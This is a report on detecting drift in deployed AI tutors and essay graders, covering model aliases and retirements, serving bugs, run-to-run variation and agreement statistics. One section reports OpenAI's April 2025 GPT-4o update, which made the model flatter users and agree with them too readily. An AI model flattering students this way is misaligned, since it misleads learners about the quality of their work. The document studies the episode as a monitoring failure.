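# Monitoring Drift in Deployed AI Tutors and Graders

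## What an AI tutor consists of and what it means for it to drift

An AI tutor is a program that discusses schoolwork with a student in ordinary language. It sends the student's words to a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to write plausible continuations, and shows the student the reply. An AI grader uses the same kind of model to score an essay or a short answer, often with comments. Some of these tools serve whole school systems, as Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo has done since 2023. Small groups of university staff build others for a single course.

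Most organisations that offer such tools rent the language model from a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs it on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. A supplier, the company or body that schools deal with, builds the educational tool around the model. Both keep changing their parts after a school has adopted the tool, so the tutor that a class uses in March may not behave like the one the school tried out in September. Methods for detecting such changes are still at an early stage. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that the field still lacks validated methods and even a common terminology.

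### The parts of a deployed tutor

*Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a tutor for first-year business students learning to program in Python. The student types a question into a web page that also holds the exercise and a code editor. The page sends the question to a program called the Prompt Manager, along with the task description and the student's current code if the student has switched that option on. The Prompt Manager labels the message so that follow-up questions stay in the same conversation, sometimes restructures it, and forwards it to an OpenAI endpoint, the address to which a tool sends requests for a named model.

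A search step then pulls relevant passages from the course's slides, code examples and assignments. The model writes a reply from those passages, the student's message and the system prompt (the supplier's standing instructions to the model). Fixed settings limit the reply's length and control how random its word choice is (the "temperature"). The reply returns by the same route as the question. Here the university is the supplier. It chose the documents, but the search runs inside OpenAI's service.

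Khanmigo's chain is longer. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software first screens the student's message for unacceptable content. It then calls a "Math Agent", a separate component that can run the student's mathematics as Python code, and adds the findings to the conversation before the main model writes its reply. Khan Academy can change the model behind the Math Agent without changing the one that writes the replies, and has done so.

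Even the system prompt may not be fixed. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British classroom trial in which the Eedi platform filled in a prompt template with the student's name, current activity, diagnosed misconception and predicted performance before every call to the model. Two students would therefore get tutors with different instructions on the same afternoon. If Eedi revised how it predicts performance, the instructions would change even though nobody had edited the template.

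| Part of the chain | Who can change it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the software that serves it | Provider | Supplier, if it re-tests; otherwise teachers and students |
| System prompt, settings, choice of model | Supplier, sometimes the teacher | Supplier knows of the edit, though perhaps not its effect |
| Added tools and documents | Supplier or course staff | Teachers who know the material |
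| Filters | Supplier or provider | Students whose messages the filter blocks |
| Students | No one party; intake, season and habits all shift | Teachers, and suppliers who study their logs |

In real products, these rows can overlap. In the statistics homework tool that *LLteacher* (2025) describes, instructors can replace the default GPT-5 with another model, such as Gemini. OpenAI is both provider and supplier of ChatGPT's study mode, which consists of instructions on top of the ordinary model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), this approach lets the company revise the behaviour quickly but leads to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". The mode works with every ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* adds that administrators of some school workspaces can require it and that parents can schedule it for certain hours. A teenager's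 tutor may therefore become a general chatbot when the scheduled hours end.

Edits to a seemingly minor part of a tutor can have large effects. Udeshi and colleagues shortened the guidance that the Math Agent passed to Khanmigo's main model, without changing the main model itself. The answer-giveaway rate, the share of conversations in which the tutor reveals the final answer before the student has tried, fell by 85.5% (± 5.6). Their explanation is that the longer guidance had weakened the effect of the system prompt. Monitoring only the main model's name would have missed this change.

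Users may notice drift before a supplier's own tests confirm it, as a case from outside education shows. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool Claude Code that worsened its output. The API, the service through which outside suppliers reach the models, was unaffected. One change was a line in the system prompt limiting the length of replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Users complained before the company's tests reproduced the problems, but at first their complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. Anthropic could inspect every part of the system, whereas a school can inspect almost none of it. Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question.

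### What counts as drift

Drift is a lasting change in how a deployed tool behaves or performs. We specify "lasting" because a language model's replies vary even when nothing has changed. A student who sends the same question twice will often get two differently worded replies, and perhaps two different hints. This is run-to-run variation, although *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls it "baseline behavioural drift". The paper measures this variation first because, without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a later difference is an effect or noise.

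A one-off fault, such as a garbled reply that a second attempt puts right, is not drift either, but longer-lasting faults are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, records a bug that degraded a small percentage of one model's responses from 5 August to 4 September. An engineer would call that a fault, but a class using a tutor built on that model would have had a worse tutor for a month. Repeated measurement could in principle have caught the problem too, so it seems sensible to count such an episode as drift for as long as it lasts.

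Tools can also differ steadily from one another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. A grader's severity is this average distance above or below a reference on the same work. These two models are 219 points apart, but neither has drifted if its severity stays constant. But if a supplier replaces one with the other, its customers experience the whole difference at once as drift.

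### Three questions for monitoring

Whether a tool has changed is the easiest thing to ask, because it requires no view of what good tutoring looks like. One sends the same inputs at two dates and compares the outputs, allowing for run-to-run variation. (Comparing averages from live use is riskier, since these also move when the students change.)

Judging whether the change helps or harms learning requires evidence from students. Khan Academy's main measure for its exercises is next-item correctness, which is how often a student who has used the tutor gets the next question right without its help. After the Math Agent edit, the tutor gave away fewer answers, but cognitive engagement, a measure of whether students reason actively instead of asking for the answer, fell by 18% (give or take 7.5). Udeshi and colleagues attribute this to students who no longer got the answer and kept asking for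 it. Next-item correctness does not appear among the significant changes, so the experiment does not show whether students learned more.

The remaining question is whether different tools agree with each other, which is separate from whether any of them changes over time. Answering it requires giving several tools the same student work and comparing the results. Tools can disagree for years while each stays stable, or agree while drifting together, which is a real possibility when two suppliers rent the same model.

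The dashboards that most software teams already have do not show whether a tutor has drifted. They count failed requests and measure waiting times. Rao and colleagues class this as operational monitoring, separate from checking that a system continues "to work as intended". A tutor that has started giving away answers still returns well-formed replies on time, so the dashboard records them as successes. Khan Academy also tracks server errors, but only as a signal to stop an experiment that has gone badly wrong.

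In the 2025 case, the bug began on 5 August, but Anthropic did not open an incident until around the start of September. A blog post by Willison titled *Anthropic* quotes the company's later admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Privacy rules also restricted which conversations its engineers could read. A dashboard can even show an improvement when quality has fallen. One of the three Claude Code changes of 2026 lowered the model's default reasoning effort to shorten long waits. That looks like an improvement on a chart of response times, but users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

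Error counts do show when a grader is no longer available. Partway through the essay study, a provider withdrew one of the twelve graders, and all twelve of Sunkavalli's test essays were refused.

### The statistics that monitoring relies on

Suppose a grader scores five essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and scores them again after an update.

| Essay | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 350 |
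| B | 500 | 450 |
| C | 600 | 550 |
| D | 700 | 650 |
| E | 800 | 750 |

The mean, or average, drops from 600 to 550. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it), is about 141 both times. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is exactly 1 between these two columns because every essay keeps its rank and its distance from the others. But if the pass mark is 600, essay C passes before the update and fails after it.

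A uniform shift of this kind does not affect correlation, whatever its size. *BenGER* (2026), a test of language models on German legal reasoning, also reports absolute errors because a grader that is stricter or more lenient than human graders by a constant amount can correlate highly with them while its scores remain far from theirs. The twelve essay graders' correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56, even though the graders had a 219-point spread in severity.

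Essay-scoring research mostly relies on quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on ordered scores and penalises large gaps far more than small ones. In the form that *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives, it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here *O* is the share of essays that one rater scored *i* and the other *j*, *E* is the share expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated, and *N* is the number of possible scores. On a six-point scale, the penalty is 0.04 for a gap of one point and 1 for a gap of five points. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and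 Saxena take from earlier work the common rule that an automated grader is acceptable for use alongside human graders if its kappa with them is at least .70.

Now suppose the human scores are the same as the "before" column. After the update, the average squared gap between the grader and the humans is 2,500. Pairing the two columns at random would give an average of 42,500. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2,500/42,500, or about 0.94, so a grader that has just failed essay C still easily meets the threshold. Kappa responds only weakly to severity in a case like this, and it doesn't show whether the grader is too harsh or too generous. If the grader had started out 50 points too generous, the same drop would have raised its kappa from 0.94 to 1.

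Kappa has other weaknesses. Doewes and colleagues show that two raters who give three essays the scores 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 reach a kappa of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, kappa rises to 0.78, although they disagree exactly as much as before. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, likewise found kappa unstable or misleading depending on the number of essays, the range of scores and how unevenly the scores are distributed. Kappa is best read alongside the plain difference in means.

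Real graders do not shift every essay's score by the same amount, so a difference in means could be due to chance. A significance level is the rate of false alarms that a tester accepts in advance. At the usual 5%, a test will signal a change in an unchanged grader about one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. It grows with the number of essays, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of that number. If score changes on individual essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average change is uncertain by about 11 points with 20 essays and by 5 with 100. A 5% test signals only when the average change is at least roughly twice that uncertainty, so it will often miss a true shift of 19 points with 20 essays but rarely with 100.

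Sunkavalli's figures follow this pattern. Re-scoring 20 essays detected four of five real shifts between model versions with a power of at least .86, while the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

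## How the model behind a tutor gets changed

The shifts in severity that Sunkavalli detected came from replacing one version of a model with another. Sometimes the supplier chooses to do this, and sometimes the provider does it by pointing an existing name at a new model or withdrawing an old one. A provider can also retrain a model, edit its instructions or change the machinery that runs it while keeping the same name. How much warning a supplier gets, and whether it can refuse, depends on how the change is made.

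### Aliases and pinned versions

A tool names a model in each request it sends to an endpoint. A pinned version, such as gpt-4-0314 (the GPT-4 of March 2023), is a name meant to keep referring to the same model. An alias, such as gpt-4, is a name that the provider may point to a newer model. When the provider does this, every tool using the alias gets the new model, even if the tool's supplier has changed nothing. This is the easiest change for a supplier to avoid, because it only has to use the pinned name.

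Google promises just two weeks' notice, by email, before it changes the model behind an alias ending in "latest". Its changelog shows that gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview (early-release) model on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A tutor built on that alias would have changed models twice between the winter holidays and the summer. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new version, according to its *Models overview*.

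A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself pinned. Anthropic promises not to update the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or the configuration behind a pinned name. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

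Moving from one pinned version to the next can still disrupt a tutor's behavior. A copy of OpenAI's technical reference on Apidog, a site for software developers, lists changes in how a model responds to the same prompt among the "backwards-compatible" changes, which customers should expect. That is reasonable for software that only needs a reply in the right format, but these changes may matter more than any others for a tutor whose system prompt forbids giving away answers.

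### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

The best-known study of a model changing while its name stays the same is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They put the same questions to the pinned March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, and the prompt asked the model to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's success rate on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result that VentureBeat and many others reported.

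Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "composite" would get none. When they ran the same models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed.

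Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which the provider does not repeat. Providers regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which is cheaper and determines which of those capabilities it displays in response to a given prompt. A model can therefore stop doing something it can still do. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the paper's programming test on similar grounds, because it failed the June version for wrapping its code in extra text, without checking whether the code was correct.

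The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labelled nearly 99% of the numbers composite. It recognised only 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% as in the first version of the paper, but its overall accuracy was higher because the new set included composites.

So the revision, using a test that no longer rewarded a single default answer, confirmed that behaviour had changed a great deal. It did not settle whether the March version could test for primes. If that version again got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means that it got about 70% of the composites right, far better than Narayanan and Kapoor found. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about four in five are divisible by 2,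 3 or 5, while Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have scored higher on Chen and colleagues' composites only because many of them were easier.

The paper's other measurements suggest a change in behaviour. GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and answered only yes or no. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap. The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" lie in an interval (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits leads to 1). Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and replies shrank from more than 2,000 characters to 10.

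A tutor that stops showing its working has become a worse tutor, even if the model could still show it with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. Distinguishing the two still helps with repair, since a supplier may be able to restore lost behaviour by rewriting its prompt. The distinction is also a reason not to judge a whole model by one test. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

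### Retirement

Pinning a model version protects a supplier only until the provider withdraws that version. OpenAI and Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, publish minimum notice periods, though OpenAI may shorten its own for safety or legal compliance. Google's definition of a stable model doesn't include a minimum notice period.

| Provider and type of model | Stated minimum notice | A recent case | Requests after that date |
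|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Fail |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | GPT-Audio: 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027 | Fail |
| OpenAI, preview | May be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 | Fail |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 | Fail |
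| Google, stable | None in the definition | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 | A newer model answers |
| Google, preview | 2 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 26 February to 9 March 2026 | A newer model answers |

The providers do not always keep to these minimums. Google gave 11 days' notice for its preview model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would stop working on 14 January 2027, when many schools will be in the middle of their year. These models appear to be generally available, and the page does not explain why they got only three months' notice. The statistics homework tool LLteacher, whose default model was GPT-5, would have to switch models by 11 December if it still uses that default.

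Requests for a model that OpenAI or Anthropic has withdrawn fail, which is inconvenient but easy to notice. Google has begun redirecting some requests to a newer model instead, which is harder to notice. Since 8 October 2026, its service has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for only eight weeks, and the changelog entry is dated the same day as the switch. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices, Google has also sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. That replacement is from a different product line as well as a later generation. Some redirected requests will fail because the newer model does not accept all the old settings. The rest will get normal replies from a model that the supplier did not choose, and an error count will not show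 the change.

The retirement date can also depend on where a supplier rents the model. Under the rules Google published in spring 2026 for its separate cloud platform, requests for a retired model typically fail, and new customers lose access a month before it is retired. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked on Google's forum why one Google page listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for a model that another page listed as having none. Anthropic's dates also do not apply to the versions of its models that Amazon and Google operate. A school would need to know where its supplier's model is hosted to work out when its tutor is due to change.

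A supplier cannot stop the model it uses from being retired. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after the shutdown date if they negotiate it with its sales staff. Otherwise, a supplier that wants to keep a version indefinitely has to use a model with downloadable weights and run it on its own machines.

Fine-tuned graders are particularly hard to replace. If a supplier has trained a version of an OpenAI model on its own scored essays, it loses that version when OpenAI retires the underlying model. From 6 January 2027, the supplier also cannot repeat the training on a successor through OpenAI's self-service platform, because existing customers can no longer start new training jobs there.

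Even a routine move to a successor model may remove settings that a supplier relied on. Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default temperature, and its latest API version drops the setting. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. A supplier that kept the temperature low to make scores more repeatable will need another way to do so.

The notice period is therefore most valuable because both versions are available at once. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both and compare the results before they switch. (It scheduled its own testing service, Evals, for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and directs users to another product.) Once the old version is gone, nobody can use it to score more essays. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes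 to make past models available again at some point, but a supplier can hardly rely on that when planning.

### Chat products and study modes

A school that uses ChatGPT directly, including its study mode, cannot pin a model version. OpenAI decides which models ChatGPT offers, and study mode runs on those models. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. API access did not change, and suppliers that use the API can keep using GPT-4o until January 2027.

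OpenAI extended education customers' access to GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users set up within ChatGPT by writing instructions. Teachers can make simple class tutors this way. But on 11 March, OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from both ordinary chats and custom GPTs, so a class tutor that a teacher had tried out on GPT-5.1 in the winter was running on a different model by the spring.

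These notices were at least an improvement on August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning as it launched GPT-5. Willison pointed out at the time that people who relied on GPT-4o for advice could feel this as a sudden loss. OpenAI restored the model after complaints. By early 2026 most ChatGPT users had moved with the default, and only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

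OpenAI also edits the instructions that ChatGPT's models receive. On 22 January 2026, it changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational and more responsive to context. OpenAI published the release note the same day. Users could select another tone but could not keep the old prompt. It is unknown whether the change affected how study mode taught. A supplier using the API writes its own system prompt, so edits like this do not reach its tutor.

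Policies for young users also change. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In August 2026, it clarified the guidance on relationships with teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. These public amendments describe intended behaviour, so a school cannot tell from them when the model its students use began to act differently, or by how much.

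### The flattering update of April 2025

Companies often train the models in chat products further without changing their names. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT during the model's first year. One, released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

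According to the longer account, from May 2025, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable replies. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results before release, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests specifically measured flattery. Users noticed the flattery within days and posted examples online. OpenAI first softened the behaviour by editing the system prompt, then restored an earlier version of the model.

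A student using ChatGPT for homework that weekend might have been praised for a weak essay or told that a mistaken algebra step was right. This harm is easy to miss because students enjoy praise and agreement. A supplier that judges its tutor by student ratings would have repeated OpenAI's mistake, and could even have recorded an improvement. OpenAI released the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday, so a school that ran a check every Wednesday would probably have seen nothing unusual.

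### Changes in serving

A model can behave differently even if its weights stay the same, because the provider also changes the software and hardware that run it. The provider may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, which slightly alters every calculation. It may also move requests to another kind of chip, or revise the router that assigns requests to servers. Anthropic says that routers, safety classifiers (filters for harmful content) and the logic for choosing words can change under a pinned name. It describes the resulting differences as minor and occasional, and advises customers who notice unexpected behaviour under a pinned name to suspect such an update first. It does not offer advance notice of these changes, and a supplier cannot decline them.

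The differences are sometimes significant. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic traced the previous month's degraded responses to three separate causes. The first was a routing error that began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

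The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English reply. The third affected how the software chose each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then chooses among the most probable ones. Two parts of this calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens highest, so the most probable token was sometimes dropped. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly unrelated conditions, such as which other requests the server was processing.

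The routing error tended to send follow-up messages back to the same wrong server, so in a class using a tutor built on one of these models, one student could have had a poor tutor for a whole conversation while a neighbour noticed nothing. A student would report a stray Thai word but not a slightly worse choice of words in a hint, and a supplier who tried to reproduce a complaint might well have got a good reply. Anthropic itself had difficulty making sense of users' complaints, which seemed to contradict each other because the three faults overlapped and affected different models at different rates.

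In the companies' own accounts, the closest parallel from 2026 is Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code that spring, which did not affect the API. Two other incidents are known mainly from customers. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that the model had begun rejecting requests as "no longer available" before its listed shutdown date. Several users' applications went offline, and one user was a student whose bachelor's thesis depended on the model. Access then returned. One user guessed that Google had disabled the wrong model, but nobody from the company explained the failure in the thread.

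In the other incident, an intermediary changed the model. Some suppliers reach models through a company that passes requests on to several providers, and that company can also substitute one model for another. A customer of Vercel, one such company, suspected from his own benchmark results that he was not getting the Gemini 3 Pro he was paying for. In the forum thread *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, Vercel confirmed that it had rerouted those requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep customers' applications running. The price was the same and the requests still succeeded, so he would have had little reason to ask without his benchmarks.

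## How much a tool varies when nothing has been changed

Vercel's customer was right to suspect a substitution, but a benchmark score can also change when the model, the prompt and the settings stay the same. To count as drift, a change has to exceed this run-to-run variation. The size of the variation depends heavily on the model and the kind of student work, so a supplier has to measure it for its own tool.

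### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. If $p_i$ is a token's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a grader is about to write a mark and gives "3" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, the mark will be a 4 in about two runs out of five. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. At temperature zero, the software takes the most likely token, so the mark should always be 3. In a tutor's reply, an early random choice can matter more than a late one, because the model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. For example,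 a reply may turn into a hint if it happens to open with a question, or into an explanation if it opens with "The".

According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature zero, depending on whether the server handles it alone or together with other requests. Many testing procedures assume instead that temperature zero makes outputs repeatable. The outputs differ because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if one adds from the left, because each 0.004 is lost in rounding, but 1.01 if one adds the two small numbers first.

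Servers process many customers' requests in batches because it is faster. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up its additions, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting rounding differences pass through the layers of the model and from one token to the next. These differences are tiny, and usually the same token still ranks first. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then be different.

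*The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that rounding is only half of the explanation. The same batch can give the same result every time, but a customer cannot control which other requests are in it. Setting a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable, does not help. Whoever runs the model would have to install software whose results do not depend on the batch. Since batches depend on traffic, a supplier that measures its baseline only on a quiet Sunday might get a different figure than it would on a Monday morning. It seems sensible to spread the repeat runs over several times of day.

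These hardware effects also change the text at temperatures above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of chip and with different batch sizes. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. Both sources of variation can therefore affect an essay on the border between two marks, but they have little effect on one that clearly deserves a 3.

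Sunkavalli estimated how much of the variation comes from temperature by having the essay graders repeat some of their scoring at a temperature of 0 instead of 0.7. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the grader. One model became perfectly repeatable at 0, but for the mid-priced and premium models the share was only 44–61%. The graders' average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 between the two settings. A supplier that loses access to the temperature setting when it moves to a newer model can therefore expect noisier scores, but a large shift in severity probably has another cause.

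### Grading the same work again

Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash grade 435 handwritten geometry papers from an entrance exam for engineering degrees in Belgium, and repeated the grading four times. The model received an image of each answer and decided whether the candidate had met each of 28 criteria. Ordinary software then added up the points to give a mark out of 40.

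The average score was almost the same in all four runs (15.16, 15.09, 15.18 and 15.10), but individual scores varied more. Only 49.0% of candidates got the same total every time, and about 7% had totals that differed by more than 3 points between their best and worst runs. All four runs agreed on whether a candidate had passed in 94.7% of cases. The other 23 candidates passed in some runs and failed in others. Their average score was 19.88, just under the pass mark of 20, so the disagreement was confined to borderline candidates.

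The least repeatable criteria came from an open-ended proof, where the model had to judge whether an argument was sufficient. For two of these criteria, all four runs agreed on only about 90% of candidates. For most criteria that required an equation or an exact value, they agreed on at least 96%.

These figures can serve as a baseline for monitoring. The difference between a candidate's scores in two runs had a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the average difference over 20 exams has an uncertainty of about 0.25 points (1.14 divided by the square root of 20). A monitor that re-scored 20 exams therefore could not distinguish a shift of less than about half a point from ordinary variation. With all 435 exams, the limit would be about 0.1 points, and the four averages above are within 0.1 points of each other. A real change of model would also alter the scores of individual exams in different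 ways, which makes detection harder than this calculation suggests.

Other models can be far less repeatable. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) had four OpenAI models grade homework from 23 students on a university machine-learning course. The students had submitted notebooks, which combine code, charts and written analysis. Each model graded the full set five times and labelled its confidence in each score as low, medium or high.

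| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest range for one student | Confidence labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% | 1.0 point | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.8% | 3.0 points | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 5.0 points | 7.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.0% | 6.5 points | 9.7% |

The sample is small, so 13.0% is three students and 65.2% is fifteen. Still, the gap is large, and it goes against the usual expectation that a newer model is safer. The changing confidence labels are a separate problem. Teachers using this system can check low-confidence scores first, so with GPT-5, which answers they review would depend partly on chance.

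Hajizada and colleagues link the difference to temperature: GPT-4.1 can run at zero, whereas the GPT-5 models they used require at least 1. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the models also differ in other ways. A fair test would also run GPT-4.1 at temperature 1. Some evidence suggests that temperature does not always matter much. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 short physics answers five times at each of several temperatures. The share of answers that got the same mark every time was 89–93% at temperature zero and 91–97% at 0.4 and 0.8.

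The same model was much less repeatable when it marked essays. The researchers had it mark 60 scripts six times at temperature zero, each script containing five short essays on the history and philosophy of physics. Only about 10% of the essays got the same mark in every run, and none of the 60 scripts got the same total every time. A script's total typically varied with a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and for some scripts the highest and lowest totals were 15 marks apart. Two companies served the model for three runs each. The average marks differed by only about 2 between companies, and the essay rankings were almost identical, so Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the variation comes from the model rather than the switch between companies.

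The share of identical marks makes essay marking look less consistent than it is when compared with the marking of short physics answers. Most of those answers were worth only one or two marks, so two runs could easily give the same mark, whereas an essay script's total can take many values. As a percentage of the scale, the difference between two runs had a standard deviation of about 3% for the geometry exams and 4–5% for the essay scripts. A monitor should use this standard deviation because the share of identical marks depends too much on how finely a scale is divided.

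Comparing a grader only with itself also reveals little about whether its marks are right. Across the six runs, DeepSeek's rankings of the scripts had a correlation of about 0.85 with one another, but only about 0.1 with the human ranking (0.15 on average without marking guidance and −0.03 with it).

The five human markers barely agreed with each other, so DeepSeek's disagreement with them does not mean that it ranked the essays badly. The average correlation between any two markers was 0.054. Even the average of their five scores is mostly noise, and an ideal marker could expect a correlation of only about 0.5 with it. The study shows that a stable ranking need not match the human one, but it cannot show which ranking was better. To monitor accuracy on essays like these, a supplier would first need human scores that agree with each other.

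### Averaging several runs

A supplier can reduce run-to-run variation by grading each essay several times and taking the average. The dependability coefficient expresses how repeatable that average is. It uses variances, which are squared standard deviations:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{replication}}/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variance between essays, $\sigma^2_{\text{replication}}$ is the variance between runs on the same essay, and $k$ is the number of runs. A value of 1 means repeating the whole procedure would give the same scores.

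Across his twelve graders, Sunkavalli estimated an essay variance of 13,716 and a replication variance of 1,877. For a single run, dependability is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88. Averaging three runs reduces the replication variance to 626 and raises dependability to 0.96. The typical run-to-run deviation drops from 43 to 25 points on the 1,000-point scale. Nine of the twelve graders reached the study's threshold of 0.80 with one run, and the other three needed two.

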